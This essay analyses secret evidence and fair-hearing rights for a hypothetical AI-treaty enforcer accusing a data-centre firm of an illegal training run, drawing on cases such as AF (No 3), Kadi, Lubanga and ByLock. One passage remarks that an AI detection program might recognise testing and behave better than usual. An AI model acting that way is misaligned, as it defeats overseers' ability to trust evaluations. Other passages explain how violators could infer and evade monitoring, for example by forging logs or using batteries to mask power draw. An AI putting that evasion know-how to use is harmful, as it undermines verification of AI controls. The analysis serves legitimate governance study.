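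The judges found almost nothing to weigh in favour of publishing either gist. A new law had required the inquest to finish hearing evidence by 1 May 2024, and it had missed the deadline. Both gists were also so short and abstract that the coroner could not have based any finding on them. Publishing one would have left its contents "hanging in the air" and encouraged rumours.

The judges still criticised the government for relying on a statement from a security service officer who had not read the seventh folder and gave only general, theoretical reasons for keeping the gist secret. They warned that such evidence could become "purely formulaic", and the government conceded that it should have provided more detail. An enforcer with hundreds of appeals to fight would be tempted to file the same statement in all of them.

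The data-centre firm would have a stronger claim to a gist than Thompson's family did, because the firm faces a sanction and an inquest punishes nobody. An inquest also has no closed procedure, and the authorities cannot end it to protect a secret, whereas an enforcer can drop its case. The judges did not decide whether an inquest carries as much weight as a civil claim when a court balances it against security. Where an appellant has a right to core disclosure, the court does no such balancing. A vague gist may be a reason to publish nothing in an inquest, but in an appeal against a sanction it means the enforcer has not yet told the appellant enough.

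### Four gists for the data-centre firm

The enforcer could describe its case against the firm in at least four ways, each more detailed than the one before.

| Gist | What the firm could rebut | What it would infer about the method |
|---|---|---|
| "We have reliable information that the firm has broken the treaty." | Nothing, beyond a general denial | Almost nothing |
| "In March the firm trained a model at this site using more than 10^24 operations." | The total, if all the site's chips together did less work than that | The enforcer can somehow detect a large run at this site |
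| "Between 2 and 31 March, about 1,000 chips at this site ran a single training job, using about 1.04 × 10^24 operations." | The dates, the number of chips, the kind of work and the total | The method can count chips and date a run to the day, which suggests a power sensor, an informant or the chips themselves |
| "For those 30 days, the site drew an extra 1.5 megawatts in a steady pattern typical of training." | All of that, and the reason for the extra electricity | The enforcer measured electricity, and could tell one pattern of use from another |

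The first gist would fail under the 2009 rule for the same reason as the remark about AE's jihadi pedigree.

Whether the second is adequate depends on the firm. A firm with only 1,000 chips can add up the hours in its maintenance log and show that the whole site did less work in those 30 days than the treaty allows. A firm with 20,000 chips and hundreds of jobs running in March would not know which job the enforcer meant. The gist names a place and a month, as the European court's example of the training camp did, but those details are less help to a firm whose data centre runs many jobs at once than to a man, who can be in only one place at a time.

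The third gist gives either firm a fair chance to show that half the chips were off for ten days, or that they were answering customers' questions. But a guilty firm would also learn from it which 30 days of records to forge. The enforcer could reduce that risk by asking the court to make the firm deposit three months of logs before reading the gist. The court would keep the logs sealed and open only the days in dispute, which would protect most of the firm's trade secrets.

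Only the fourth gist would prompt the firm to mention its cooling plant. The 2009 rule would probably not require that gist, because it describes the evidence and not the allegation. Disclosing it would also harm the enforcer most, since the next violator would know to buy batteries. A court could get the same explanation from the firm by combining the third gist with the standard list of questions described earlier. That would give the firm nearly everything the fourth gist would, while doing the enforcer no more harm than the third gist alone.

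The enforcer would still resist the third gist if it followed British practice. The special advocates in *AF (No 3)* described how courts usually decided whether disclosure would cause harm. Courts assumed that anything a suspect learned would reach the whole world. They counted a disclosure as harmful even if it only strengthened an existing suspicion, so a man's belief that the government was tapping his phone was no reason to confirm it. They also ignored whether a document might help to clear him. By those standards, the dates and the number of chips would stay secret, because they might strengthen the firm's suspicion about its electricity meter. The firm would get them only if it had a right to core disclosure.

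### When the allegation reveals the method

Sometimes even the second gist reveals too much. Imagine that the firm trained its model in a sealed hall with its own generator, and that only three engineers knew the hall was in use. One of them told the enforcer. Any specific allegation about the hall will show the firm that one of the three talked, and withholding the informant's name will not protect him for long.

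In *AF (No 3)*, Lord Brown accepted that an allegation sometimes cannot be separated from the evidence for it, or that the evidence cannot be separated from the informant or technique that produced it. In those cases, he said, national security may have to give way to a fair hearing. Lord Hope added that if there were many such cases, the control order system would be unsustainable.

The enforcer could withdraw the case, which may do less damage than disclosure. In the earlier example, fourteen disclosures cut the enforcer's detection rate from 40 to 9.2 per cent and made cheating profitable. If it instead dropped one in ten of the cases it detected, it would punish 36 per cent of violators, and that figure would not keep falling. It could drop three quarters of its cases and still punish the 10 per cent of violators needed for deterrence.

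This calculation assumes that violators cannot choose which cases the enforcer drops. In practice, they would learn to confine every secret run to a few trusted people, so that any allegation would reveal who the informant was. Deterrence also will not be enough for people who fear a single catastrophic run.

A lesser measure is often better than withdrawal. The enforcer might leave the site open but hold back new chips, or send inspectors every month. Under the reasoning in *Tariq*, less serious consequences justify less disclosure. But an enforcer could exploit this by imposing a dozen small burdens on a data centre instead of closing it, and claiming that each is too minor to need an explanation. A court should judge such measures by their combined effect. *QX* is a useful precedent, because even duties to report and attend appointments were intrusive enough there for Article 6 to apply.

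The most promising course is to use the secret tip only to find other evidence. Inspectors could visit the sealed hall, examine the chips and bring a case based entirely on what they found. The firm could then see and challenge all the evidence the enforcer used against it.

This protects the informant only if the visit looks routine. Suppose the enforcer oversees 1,000 declared sites and each month picks 400 at random, then adds six because of secret tips. Only six of the 406 visits, about 1.5 per cent, result from tips, so the firm has little reason to suspect its engineers. If the enforcer picked only ten sites at random, six of its 16 visits would result from tips, and a guilty firm might well start questioning the three men.

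American investigators call a similar practice parallel construction. It becomes abusive when they hide the original tip from the court as well, because then nobody can ask whether they obtained it lawfully. The enforcer should tell the judge and the special advocate what led it to the site, even if it never tells the firm.

Inspectors may also arrive too late, since a large run can finish within days and the firm could delete the model before they reached the hall. The enforcer could order a short halt on secret grounds while they searched, as long as a judge could end it and the enforcer paid for the lost time if it found nothing. After the search, the enforcer would have to either disclose enough of the allegation for the firm to answer it or let the site reopen. If the tip was true, reopening the site would mean letting a guilty firm go to protect the engineer who reported it.

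## When the hidden method is software

Suppose a program, rather than an engineer, had led the enforcer to the data-centre firm. The program compared the electricity records of 100,000 sites around the world, scored each one, and flagged the firm's site as probably hosting an illegal training run. The enforcer wants to keep the program secret so that violators cannot use a copy to learn how to evade it.

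If an informant had accused the firm, the special advocate could have looked for a grudge or a gap in his memory, but she can't cross-examine a program. The analyst who signed the closure order may know only that the site's score was high. The program also scored 99,999 other sites in the same way, so if it was wrong about this one, it has probably been wrong about others.

### The double black box

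Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls governments' secret use of AI a "double black box". In a lecture reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), she described one box as the secrecy around national security work and the other as an AI system that the officials using it may not understand.

In a closed hearing, the judge and the special advocate may see everything the enforcer has and still find nothing that explains the software's score. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, often billions of them, that a computer adjusted during training. A lawyer who reads them will not learn why the model flagged one data centre and not another.

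The office of the US Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misrepresented them to the court that supervises such surveillance, according to *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from Deeks's book. Those tools were simpler and did not involve AI. Deeks expects such errors to become common when AI is involved.

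In the BBC case, MI5's head of communications had made the calls himself, and a recording eventually proved what he had said. If a model mistakes a cooling plant for a training run, there may be no colleague who knows about the mistake and no recording that proves it.

Deeks also warns of "double unaccountability". Secrecy hides which office made a mistake, and with AI it is unclear whether to blame the engineers who trained the system, the contractor who supplied it or the official who relied on it. She mentions that Volvo accepts responsibility in advance for accidents caused by its self-driving cars. A treaty could similarly make the enforcer pay for every wrongful closure, so that a wrongly closed firm would not have to find out who was at fault.

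A program has one advantage over a human witness. Anyone who kept a copy can run it again, while a human analyst cannot forget his first opinion and judge the same readings afresh. The special advocate could ask what score the site would get if half its chips were switched off for ten days. She could also give the program the records of a site that installed a cooling plant and trained nothing.

But the enforcer must have saved the exact version and data it used in March. If a guardian AI learns from every new reading, the system that closed the site may no longer exist by the time of the appeal.

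### Nineteen violators and a hundred innocent firms

Suppose 20 of the 100,000 sites are breaking the rules. The program flags 95 per cent of violators and 0.1 per cent of the sites that obey the rules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Law-abiding sites | 100 | 99,880 | 99,980 |
| All sites | 119 | 99,881 | 100,000 |

Before anyone looks at other evidence, the chance that a firm flagged by the program is guilty is 19 in 119, or 16 per cent. The program clears 99.9 per cent of innocent sites, but there are so many of them that it still flags about five times as many innocent sites as guilty ones. A judge who hears only the 99.9 per cent figure may think the firm is almost certainly guilty.

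European governments have had a similar experience with air passengers. An EU directive requires airlines to hand over booking data, which programs compare with databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) records that when officials reviewed the people flagged in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were false matches. The judges still upheld the directive, subject to strict limits, partly because officials must review each match before anyone acts on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the judges did not say how many false matches would be too many.

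A 16 per cent chance of guilt is a very good reason to inspect a site, but a much weaker reason to close it for longer than the inspectors need. Inspectors who visited the 119 flagged sites would reach 19 of the 20 violators, while 119 random visits would probably reach none.

The firm can argue all this without seeing the program's code, but it needs to know how many sites the program screened and how often it flags innocent ones. The enforcer can keep the detection rate secret, because even a program that caught all 20 violators would leave the chance of guilt at only 17 per cent. Violators would find the detection rate far more useful than the firm would, especially if it showed that the program misses most small sites.

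The two sides would also argue about the number of violators, which nobody knows because some escape detection. If there were 200 violators instead of 20, the chance that a flagged firm was guilty would be 66 per cent. The enforcer should have to justify its estimate of that number with evidence other than the program's own results.

The average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose 1,000 of the sites had just installed new cooling plants, and the program wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, producing 50 of the 100 false alarms. If violators are no more common among these sites than elsewhere, a flagged site with a new cooling plant has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being guilty, compared with about 27 per cent for the other flagged sites. The firm would therefore gain more from learning which kinds of site the enforcer used to test the program than from reading its source code, which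 would not reveal how often the program wrongly flags sites with new cooling plants.

An enforcer may struggle to prove even its program's average false alarm rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, it would need to test the program on about 3,000 sites known to be innocent and get no false alarms. A guardian AI might claim a rate a hundred times lower, which would leave one innocent firm among the 20 accused. Testing that claim the same way would take about 300,000 innocent sites, three times as many as the AI watches. It could test the same sites over several months, but a cooling plant that triggers a false alarm in March will probably trigger another in April.

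The enforcer would also need examples of real violations. It could arrange secret test runs at sites that agreed to take part. If the program caught 19 of 20 runs, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent.

Turkey's pursuit of people who used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, shows how many people a single error can affect. The authorities blamed an attempted coup in July 2016 on followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, and the courts treated use of the app as proof of belonging to his organisation. According to Statewatch, the authorities purged or arrested more than 90,000 people for allegedly using ByLock.

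The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) describes how Turkey's intelligence agency built its list of ByLock users. The agency obtained data from ByLock's server and looked for Turkish phone and internet accounts that had connected to the server's addresses. A March 2017 list had 129,862 users. That December, the authorities removed 11,480 people because a trap application called Purple Brain had connected them to the server without their knowledge.

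An investigator who misread one phone record would have harmed only one suspect. But the authorities could also clear all these people together, because they were on the list for the same reason. A treaty should require the enforcer to do the same. If one firm proves that the program mistakes cooling plants for training runs, the enforcer should recheck every site it has closed on the same basis, including those whose owners never appealed.

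### When the firm needs the code

Error rates would not have helped Jay Michaud, a defendant from Washington State. In February 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for sharing child sexual abuse images, and ran it for about two weeks. Visitors used Tor, software that conceals internet addresses, so the FBI sent their computers a program that reported their real addresses. Prosecutors charged Michaud after the FBI traced a visitor's address to him.

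The government gave the defendant's lawyers the part of the program that collected the address, but not the exploit, the part that broke into the computer. The lawyers wanted to know whether the FBI had done more than its warrant allowed, or had left the computer open to someone else who could have put images there. An FBI agent replied that knowing how someone unlocked a front door tells you nothing about what he did inside.

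In May 2016, in *United States v. Michaud*, Judge Robert Bryan let the government keep its exploit code secret but excluded the evidence obtained with it. He had heard the government's reasons for secrecy in private and accepted them, but he also accepted that the defence needed the code. Prosecutors appealed, then dropped the case in March 2017 rather than disclose the code. Judges in several other Playpen cases decided that the defence did not need the code and let those prosecutions continue.

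The agent's comparison overlooks that someone who breaks a lock may leave the door open for others. A method that can change the evidence needs closer inspection than one that only observes. A sensor on a power line cannot create a training run, so the firm loses little if the sensor's design stays secret. But if the enforcer used a program to copy logs from the firm's computers, the firm would need to know whether the program could have altered the logs. An expert could examine the code on the firm's behalf under the kind of protective order Wexler recommends.

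### What the judge must see

Bryan heard what the government wanted to hide, but the Dutch judges who ruled on SyRI (System Risk Indication) in February 2020 did not get enough information to check their government's description of the system. The Dutch government used SyRI to combine records from many public bodies and flag people who seemed likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. It would not publish the risk model because it said people could change their behaviour to avoid suspicion, and it did not automatically tell people that they had been flagged.

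The District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life. Nobody could check how the system reached its results or whether it discriminated against poorer people and immigrants. The government did not appeal. The ruling seems to leave room for a secret model if someone independent can examine it, but the government had not offered such a review.

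The EU's judges went into more detail in the air passenger case. Officials do not have to show a passenger the criteria or the program when they first make a decision, but they must explain how both work clearly enough for the passenger to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, both the judge and the passenger must be able to examine all the evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them, but the passenger's access can be restricted where state security is under threat. An enforcer would probably claim that exception in every case, which would leave only the judge to examine the evidence.

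The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. It reasoned that people might be unable to find out why such a program had flagged a passenger, which could make human review redundant and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy. The ruling rested partly on the directive's requirement that criteria be "pre-determined", so a treaty could allow such systems. An enforcer could also train a model, freeze it and have people review each update. That would solve the problem of changing criteria, but people might still be unable to tell why the model flagged someone. A guardian AI that rewrote its own methods every hour would have both problems.

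Such an AI could presumably explain itself fluently, but the explanation might not match what it had done. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment to refuse a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent showed that her credit was very good. The agency said a trade secret protected the rest.

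The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The agency did not have to give her the whole algorithm, and a complex formula would not have been a proper explanation. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much CK could see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally refused access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

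The data-centre firm could not use this ruling directly, because EU data protection law protects people, not companies. But the special advocate could borrow the ruling's word "actually" and test whether the enforcer's stated reason is the one the program actually used. If the enforcer says it flagged the site for its steady power draw, she can ask it to rerun the program with a more uneven draw. If the score barely changes, that would suggest the explanation is wrong.

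The judges also suggested telling CK how different facts about her would have changed the result. That is useful to someone who wants a phone contract, but it could be dangerous in the firm's case. If the enforcer said that the site would have escaped suspicion had its power draw varied by 10 per cent, the next violator would know how to avoid detection. The enforcer should give such explanations only to the judge and the special advocate.

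### Raw data about the appellant

One way to protect a program is to keep it secret but give the appellant the data it used. European courts have had to decide whether that is enough in cases about EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that organised criminals used. French investigators obtained its users' messages and passed them to other countries, and Europol has linked the data to nearly 6,500 arrests. Computer Weekly's *Germany European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat* reports that France refused to disclose how it had obtained and processed the messages because of "defence secrecy".

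In April 2024 the EU's highest court ruled on Germany's use of the EncroChat messages. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case* reports that a defendant must be able "to comment effectively" on evidence likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. If he cannot, the national court must exclude that evidence. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024) complained that EU law gave defendants very little help beyond this, since it left arguments about the integrity of the data to each trial court.

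A defendant who receives his messages can deny writing them or dispute their meaning. He will find it harder to discover that the police software lost half of a conversation or attached it to the wrong account. The data-centre firm would have even more trouble challenging a bare table of electricity readings, and the table could also reveal the sensor.

In the ByLock case, Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, never got the raw data the intelligence agency had used to identify him. Turkish officials later said that they could not sort the data by user without processing them first, and that the full set contained information about many other suspects. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that there might have been good reasons to withhold the data, and that a defendant has no right to search everything the authorities hold.

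The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found his trial unfair by 16 votes to one, according to its *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). The Turkish courts had never told him why he could not have the data and had not answered his request for an independent examination. The appeal court had asked for the content of his messages, then ruled before it arrived. The European Court said that if the defence cannot test the evidence directly, the trial court must give that evidence "the most searching scrutiny". In 2025 it reached the same conclusion about the trials of 239 more people, according to Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025).

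Raw data also help only if nobody has altered them. The Turkish authorities had given the ByLock data a hash, a digital fingerprint that stops matching if anyone edits the file. But their precautions protected the data only from the day the intelligence agency handed them over, and the agency had apparently held them for many months by then. The enforcer should fingerprint each reading when the sensor records it and give the fingerprint to someone else to keep.

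### Error rates and independent tests

The enforcer could publish its false alarm rate without revealing the program, although a detailed breakdown might give the method away. If it reported unusually many false alarms at sites with new cooling plants, violators would guess that it was measuring electricity. It could avoid this by publishing rates for a long list of site types, including many that make no difference. Published rates also go out of date when the program changes or data centres install new equipment.

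A court might instead ask an independent expert to test the program. The expert would need the program itself and a set of sites whose activities someone other than the enforcer had verified. Consulting more experts does not add independent tests if they all rely on the same official report. In Yalçınkaya's case, the appeal court appointed an expert who saw only the reports and records already in the file. In 2020 the Turkish authorities commissioned other specialists, who relied on public information and on reports by the intelligence agency and the police.

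Even a good test of the program may not apply to the case in court. The enforcer may have updated the program since the test, or the expert may have tested it only on large sites when the firm's site is small. If the program is a capable AI, it may recognise that it is being tested and take more care than it does in ordinary work.

### Confirmation by a second method

Suppose the enforcer checks the 119 flagged sites with a second method that confirms 90 per cent of violators and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of innocent sites. About 17 violators and one innocent site would remain, so the chance that a given site is guilty rises from 16 per cent before the check to 94 per cent after it. The enforcer could present the second method openly and keep the program secret.

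The gain depends on the two methods making different mistakes. If the second method measures heat from the building, a new cooling plant may trigger a false alarm there as well. The 50 false alarms from cooling plants would then survive the check, and the chance of guilt would be only about 25 per cent. An analyst may also see what he expects once he knows that the program has flagged a site. The enforcer could mix the 119 flagged sites with 500 others and not tell him which are which.

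American law may be moving towards requiring a second source of evidence. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a claim against a detective accused of relying solely on a face recognition match. The judge said the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case is at an early stage and is not about disclosure. But the arrested man, Alain Vizcay Osorio, got the charges dropped by proving he was not at the bank when someone presented the suspicious cheque. He could do that without knowing anything about the software because he knew the place and time of the alleged offence.

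Confirmation can also prove something other than what needs proving. In Yalçınkaya's case, the Turkish appeal court compared the intelligence agency's data with connection records from telephone companies. The Purple Brain episode had shown that connection records could mislead on their own, but here the agency had also found a user account for him on ByLock's server. The Strasbourg judges saw no sufficient reason to doubt that he had used ByLock.

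However, the prosecution's case also depended on the claim that only members of the organisation used ByLock. The intelligence agency had drawn that conclusion partly from the same raw data, and the telephone records could not confirm it. For about two years, anyone could download the app from a public app store. The Turkish courts did not properly examine how they could rule out use by non-members.

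The data-centre firm could face the same gap. A satellite image might confirm that the site was busy throughout March, and chip sales records might confirm that it had 1,000 chips. The firm would accept both facts, because it and the enforcer disagree about what the chips were doing. Only the secret program distinguishes training from answering customers' questions, so the disputed part of the accusation remains unconfirmed.

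Inspectors might arrive too late to settle that, and the program's score would then be the only evidence of an illegal run. If the court accepted the score as sufficient proof in every such case, the enforcer would close about five innocent sites for each guilty one.

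## Secret intelligence in international enforcement

In the examples so far, the enforcer owned its sensor, program and readings, so it could always choose between disclosing evidence and giving up part of its case. A treaty agency would often have less freedom. If an American satellite or a Chinese informant led it to the data-centre firm, the evidence would belong to the state or agency that supplied it. This "information owner" decides who may see the evidence. If a judge ordered the enforcer to give the firm a gist, the enforcer could truthfully answer that the owner had refused.

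National courts face this problem mainly when a foreign ally has supplied the evidence. Otherwise, a court can order its own government's agencies to search their files, and the government can vet the lawyers who read them. An international court has no intelligence agency of its own and can rarely force a state to hand over a document. It would also need lawyers whom rival states all trust with their secrets.

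### Evidence on the owner's terms

War crimes prosecutors have worked with secret intelligence since the 1990s. *Standards of Admissibility for U.S. Intelligence as Evidence in International Criminal Proceedings* (Ripley, 2025) uses interviews with former prosecutors and officials to trace how American agencies influenced the rules. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia started with no rule on state secrets. In October 1994 it adopted Rule 70(B), which covers information that a prosecutor receives in confidence and uses solely to find new evidence. The prosecutor may not disclose that information or its source without the supplier's consent.

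Lawyers call this sharing on a "leads only" basis. A state can tell the prosecutor where a mass grave is, and the prosecutor can dig there and present the bodies as evidence without revealing how the state knew. Louise Arbour, one of the tribunal's chief prosecutors, called the rule "the only mechanism by which we can have access to military intelligence". The International Criminal Court and the courts for Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Lebanon adopted similar rules.

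Stephen Rapp, a former American war crimes ambassador, told Ripley that the CIA and the tribunal's prosecutors negotiated these terms in 1996. The rule predates 1996, so those talks could have shaped only its later amendments. A 1997 amendment lets a supplier's witnesses refuse to answer questions on grounds of confidentiality.

Politics also affects what the owners of intelligence share. David Crane had been a lawyer for the US Defense Intelligence Agency before he became chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone. He had read American files on West Africa but could not use them, and his office got nothing when it asked Washington for evidence. Crane blamed the Bush administration's hostility to international courts and its anger at his indictment of Liberia's president, Charles Taylor. Rapp, who later held the same post, thought the Americans had little to share. Crane managed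 with help from other countries and from his office's own informants, some close to Taylor.

Sharing intelligence selectively can make enforcement unfair even if every case is sound. Suppose American intelligence can find four in ten violators anywhere in the world, but Washington tells the enforcer nothing about firms in allied countries. Those firms face no risk from American intelligence, while their competitors elsewhere face a 40 per cent chance of detection if they commit violations. A court that heard one appeal at a time would miss this disparity, because every firm before it would be guilty and the evidence would be good.

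### The Lubanga trial

The International Criminal Court's first trial nearly collapsed because the prosecutor had promised too much secrecy. Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, faced charges of using child soldiers. The prosecutor had accepted more than 200 documents in confidence, most of them from the United Nations, and some might have helped the defence. The organisations that provided them would not let Lubanga's lawyers, or even the judges, see them.

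In June 2008 the judges halted the case before the trial opened. The court's rules let a prosecutor accept confidential material in exceptional cases, to find leads. The judges held that the prosecutor had instead collected ordinary evidence in confidence and then asked the suppliers which items he could use. According to Ripley, the appeal judges agreed that withholding the documents threatened a fair trial. The suppliers then let the judges read everything. The trial began in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

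The suppliers changed their minds within months, once a suspected war criminal might go free because of them. An AI enforcer's suppliers would face similar pressure if a court threatened to let the data centre reopen. But the enforcer would be safer settling the question earlier. It could base lasting measures only on material that the owner had agreed to let the judge and a special advocate read. Some owners would then share less, or share only leads.

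### Iran and the "alleged studies"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had a similar problem with Iran, but no judge could force the countries that gave it intelligence to choose. From 2005 the United States and other countries gave the agency documents that seemed to describe secret work on uranium, high explosives and a missile warhead. The agency called this work the "alleged studies". Iran said the documents were forgeries and asked for copies.

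In June 2008 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told its board that much of the material had arrived only in electronic form and that he was not allowed to give Iran copies (ElBaradei, 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). He thought releasing the less sensitive documents "would clearly help the Agency in its investigations". In September he publicly asked the suppliers for permission. He also criticised Iran, which had admitted that some names in the documents were correct but would not explain which other parts were true.

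Iran says, in an account reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, that it saw the documents only on a screen, although it gave the agency more than 200 pages of answers. One disputed item was a 2003 letter with handwritten notes. Common Dreams (2008), citing one unnamed American source, reported that Washington refused to supply a copy because Iranian security officers might recognise the handwriting. A typed copy would have protected the writer, but Iran could not have used it to show that someone had faked the handwriting.

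Forgery was a real possibility. In March 2003 ElBaradei had told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. His staff had compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and identified the forgeries within weeks of receiving them.

The agency published a long summary of its evidence on Iran in 2011. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. If that is right, the secrecy did not lead the agency to accuse an innocent state. But the investigation took a decade. Iran caused much of the delay by withholding documents and witnesses, and the suppliers' refusal gave it a credible excuse.

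### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had much more to lose from secret evidence. In October 2001 the UN Security Council put him on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets there, but nobody told him why. Council members can propose names based on their own intelligence, and the EU had no evidence of its own against him.

In September 2008 the EU's highest court held that freezing Kadi's assets had breached his rights to a hearing and to effective review by a court. It gave the EU three months to correct the breach. The EU sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen, so he sued again.

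The same court ruled for him in July 2013. One reason given for sanctioning him was that he had owned Albanian firms that passed money to extremists. The judges found this too vague because it did not name the firms or the extremists, or say when any of it happened. Other reasons were specific enough to answer, and Kadi had answered them in detail, but the EU had no evidence to rebut his answers. The court was willing to read secret evidence without showing it to him, but if an authority cannot produce such evidence, the judges must decide without it.

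A treaty agency would depend on national authorities to cut off a site's power or freeze a firm's money, so national courts could end up hearing appeals against its orders even if the treaty did not provide for them. Several might refuse to enforce an order if they had never seen the evidence for it. A guardian AI that could switch off the chips itself would not need the help of national authorities or courts.

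While Kadi's cases were going on, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review listings on what is now the Islamic State and al-Qaeda list. The first, Kimberly Prost, was a former judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal. The Ombudsperson spends several months collecting information from states, then puts the case to the listed person as far as confidentiality allows. The Ombudsperson takes his answers back to the states and recommends removing him from the list unless the information gives a reasonable and credible basis for listing him now.

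Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone from the list has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee vote to keep the person on it or one member refers the matter to the Security Council. Most people who have completed the process have been removed. Kadi was removed in October 2012, after 11 years on the list and before he won his second case.

The Ombudsperson cannot order a state to show her anything, and she sees classified material only through arrangements with individual governments. But if a state shows her nothing, she may recommend removal for lack of information. Such an investigator would help the data-centre firm because, unlike a British special advocate, she can keep talking to the petitioner after reading secret material, so she could ask the firm about the cooling plant. However, she only makes recommendations, and the Security Council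 can overrule her without proving anything to a judge.

### Inference when a state withholds evidence

An international court that cannot compel a state to produce evidence may still draw conclusions from its absence. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines.

In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ruled that a victim state may rely more freely on inference when another state has exclusive control of the territory where the evidence lies, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, and its lookouts could hardly have missed ships laying mines there. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the British destroyers that hit the mines.

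Britain withheld evidence too. Albania considered the voyage a provocation, and the judges asked to see the navy's orders for it. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The judges based their conclusions on the events themselves and inferred nothing further from the refusal.

*Corfu Channel* therefore somewhat helps an enforcer against a state that controls a suspect site, but a refusal to cooperate is weak evidence by itself. Suppose the secret program has flagged the data-centre firm's site, which leaves a 16 per cent chance of guilt, and the host state then refuses to admit inspectors. If nine in ten guilty states would refuse, and three in ten innocent ones would also refuse to protect military secrets, the refusal raises the chance of guilt to 36 per cent. The court would need much more evidence to remove reasonable doubt.

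A court should also give the enforcer less leeway than Britain received, because the enforcer chooses which accusations to make. If it withholds a sensor's maintenance records, the court should be free to infer that the sensor was unreliable.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The firm's limit comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty has two versions: a 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both would create an agency that collects intelligence from member states and an Executive Council that judges violations. They differ mainly in how much power they give to the United States and China.

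| | Website draft | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Access to the agency's information | No state has a right to all of it | The United States and China receive everything, unfiltered |
| Interviews with AI researchers | The agency conducts them | The United States and China conduct them |
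| Review of the use of force | The Council, which reports to all member states | The Council alone |

Scher and colleagues write that giving the agency a self-sufficient intelligence service would be unprecedented, and they consider it unnecessary because states afraid of superintelligence will spy on each other anyway. The agency would have to assure those states that it could protect their methods. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling the protection of sensitive information on the rule among intelligence services that nobody may pass on shared material without the originator's permission. They note that this rule can keep material even from oversight bodies. It might also keep material from a judge or special advocate.

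The website's larger Council would be fairer to the accused but worse at keeping secrets. If ten people in each delegation read a file, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year, as assumed earlier, the yearly chance of a leak is 14 per cent with 15 delegations and 2 per cent with two. These figures exclude the risk that a state deliberately passes the file to the accused.

Both versions would give whistleblowers strong protection. Member states would offer asylum to them and their families, and the agency could reveal their names only when "strictly necessary". *Article X* of the website draft limits this protection to people who act in good faith. But a firm that cannot find out who accused it will struggle to show that the accuser, perhaps a dismissed engineer, acted in bad faith. The draft does not say whether a fair hearing could make it necessary to reveal the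 name.

If the United States suspected the data-centre firm, it would notify the firm's government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the United States was not satisfied, it could take the matter to the Council, which could hold "closed technical sessions". The Council could then order extra monitoring, require the state to give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes.

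The provisions on inspections, disputes and force give the accused no right to see the evidence. The accuser has to share its concern, but not the reasons for it. The Council must provide "appropriate information" about the concern, but the provisions don't specify who receives it or who decides what is appropriate. The firm has no role, since only states can take part.

Article IV of the website draft comes closest to requiring disclosure. If the agency decides that a training run broke the treaty, it must give every member state, presumably including the accused, enough information to judge for itself. But this covers only runs that a state has declared in advance, not secret runs, where the evidence is most likely to come from spies.

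Article II of the website draft makes this omission more serious. Under it, everyone must assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and such an attempt is the ground for using force. To avoid a strike, the firm would have to show that the run was smaller than alleged or never happened, because proving that its model was harmless would not be enough. It might have to do this without seeing the enforcer's estimate.

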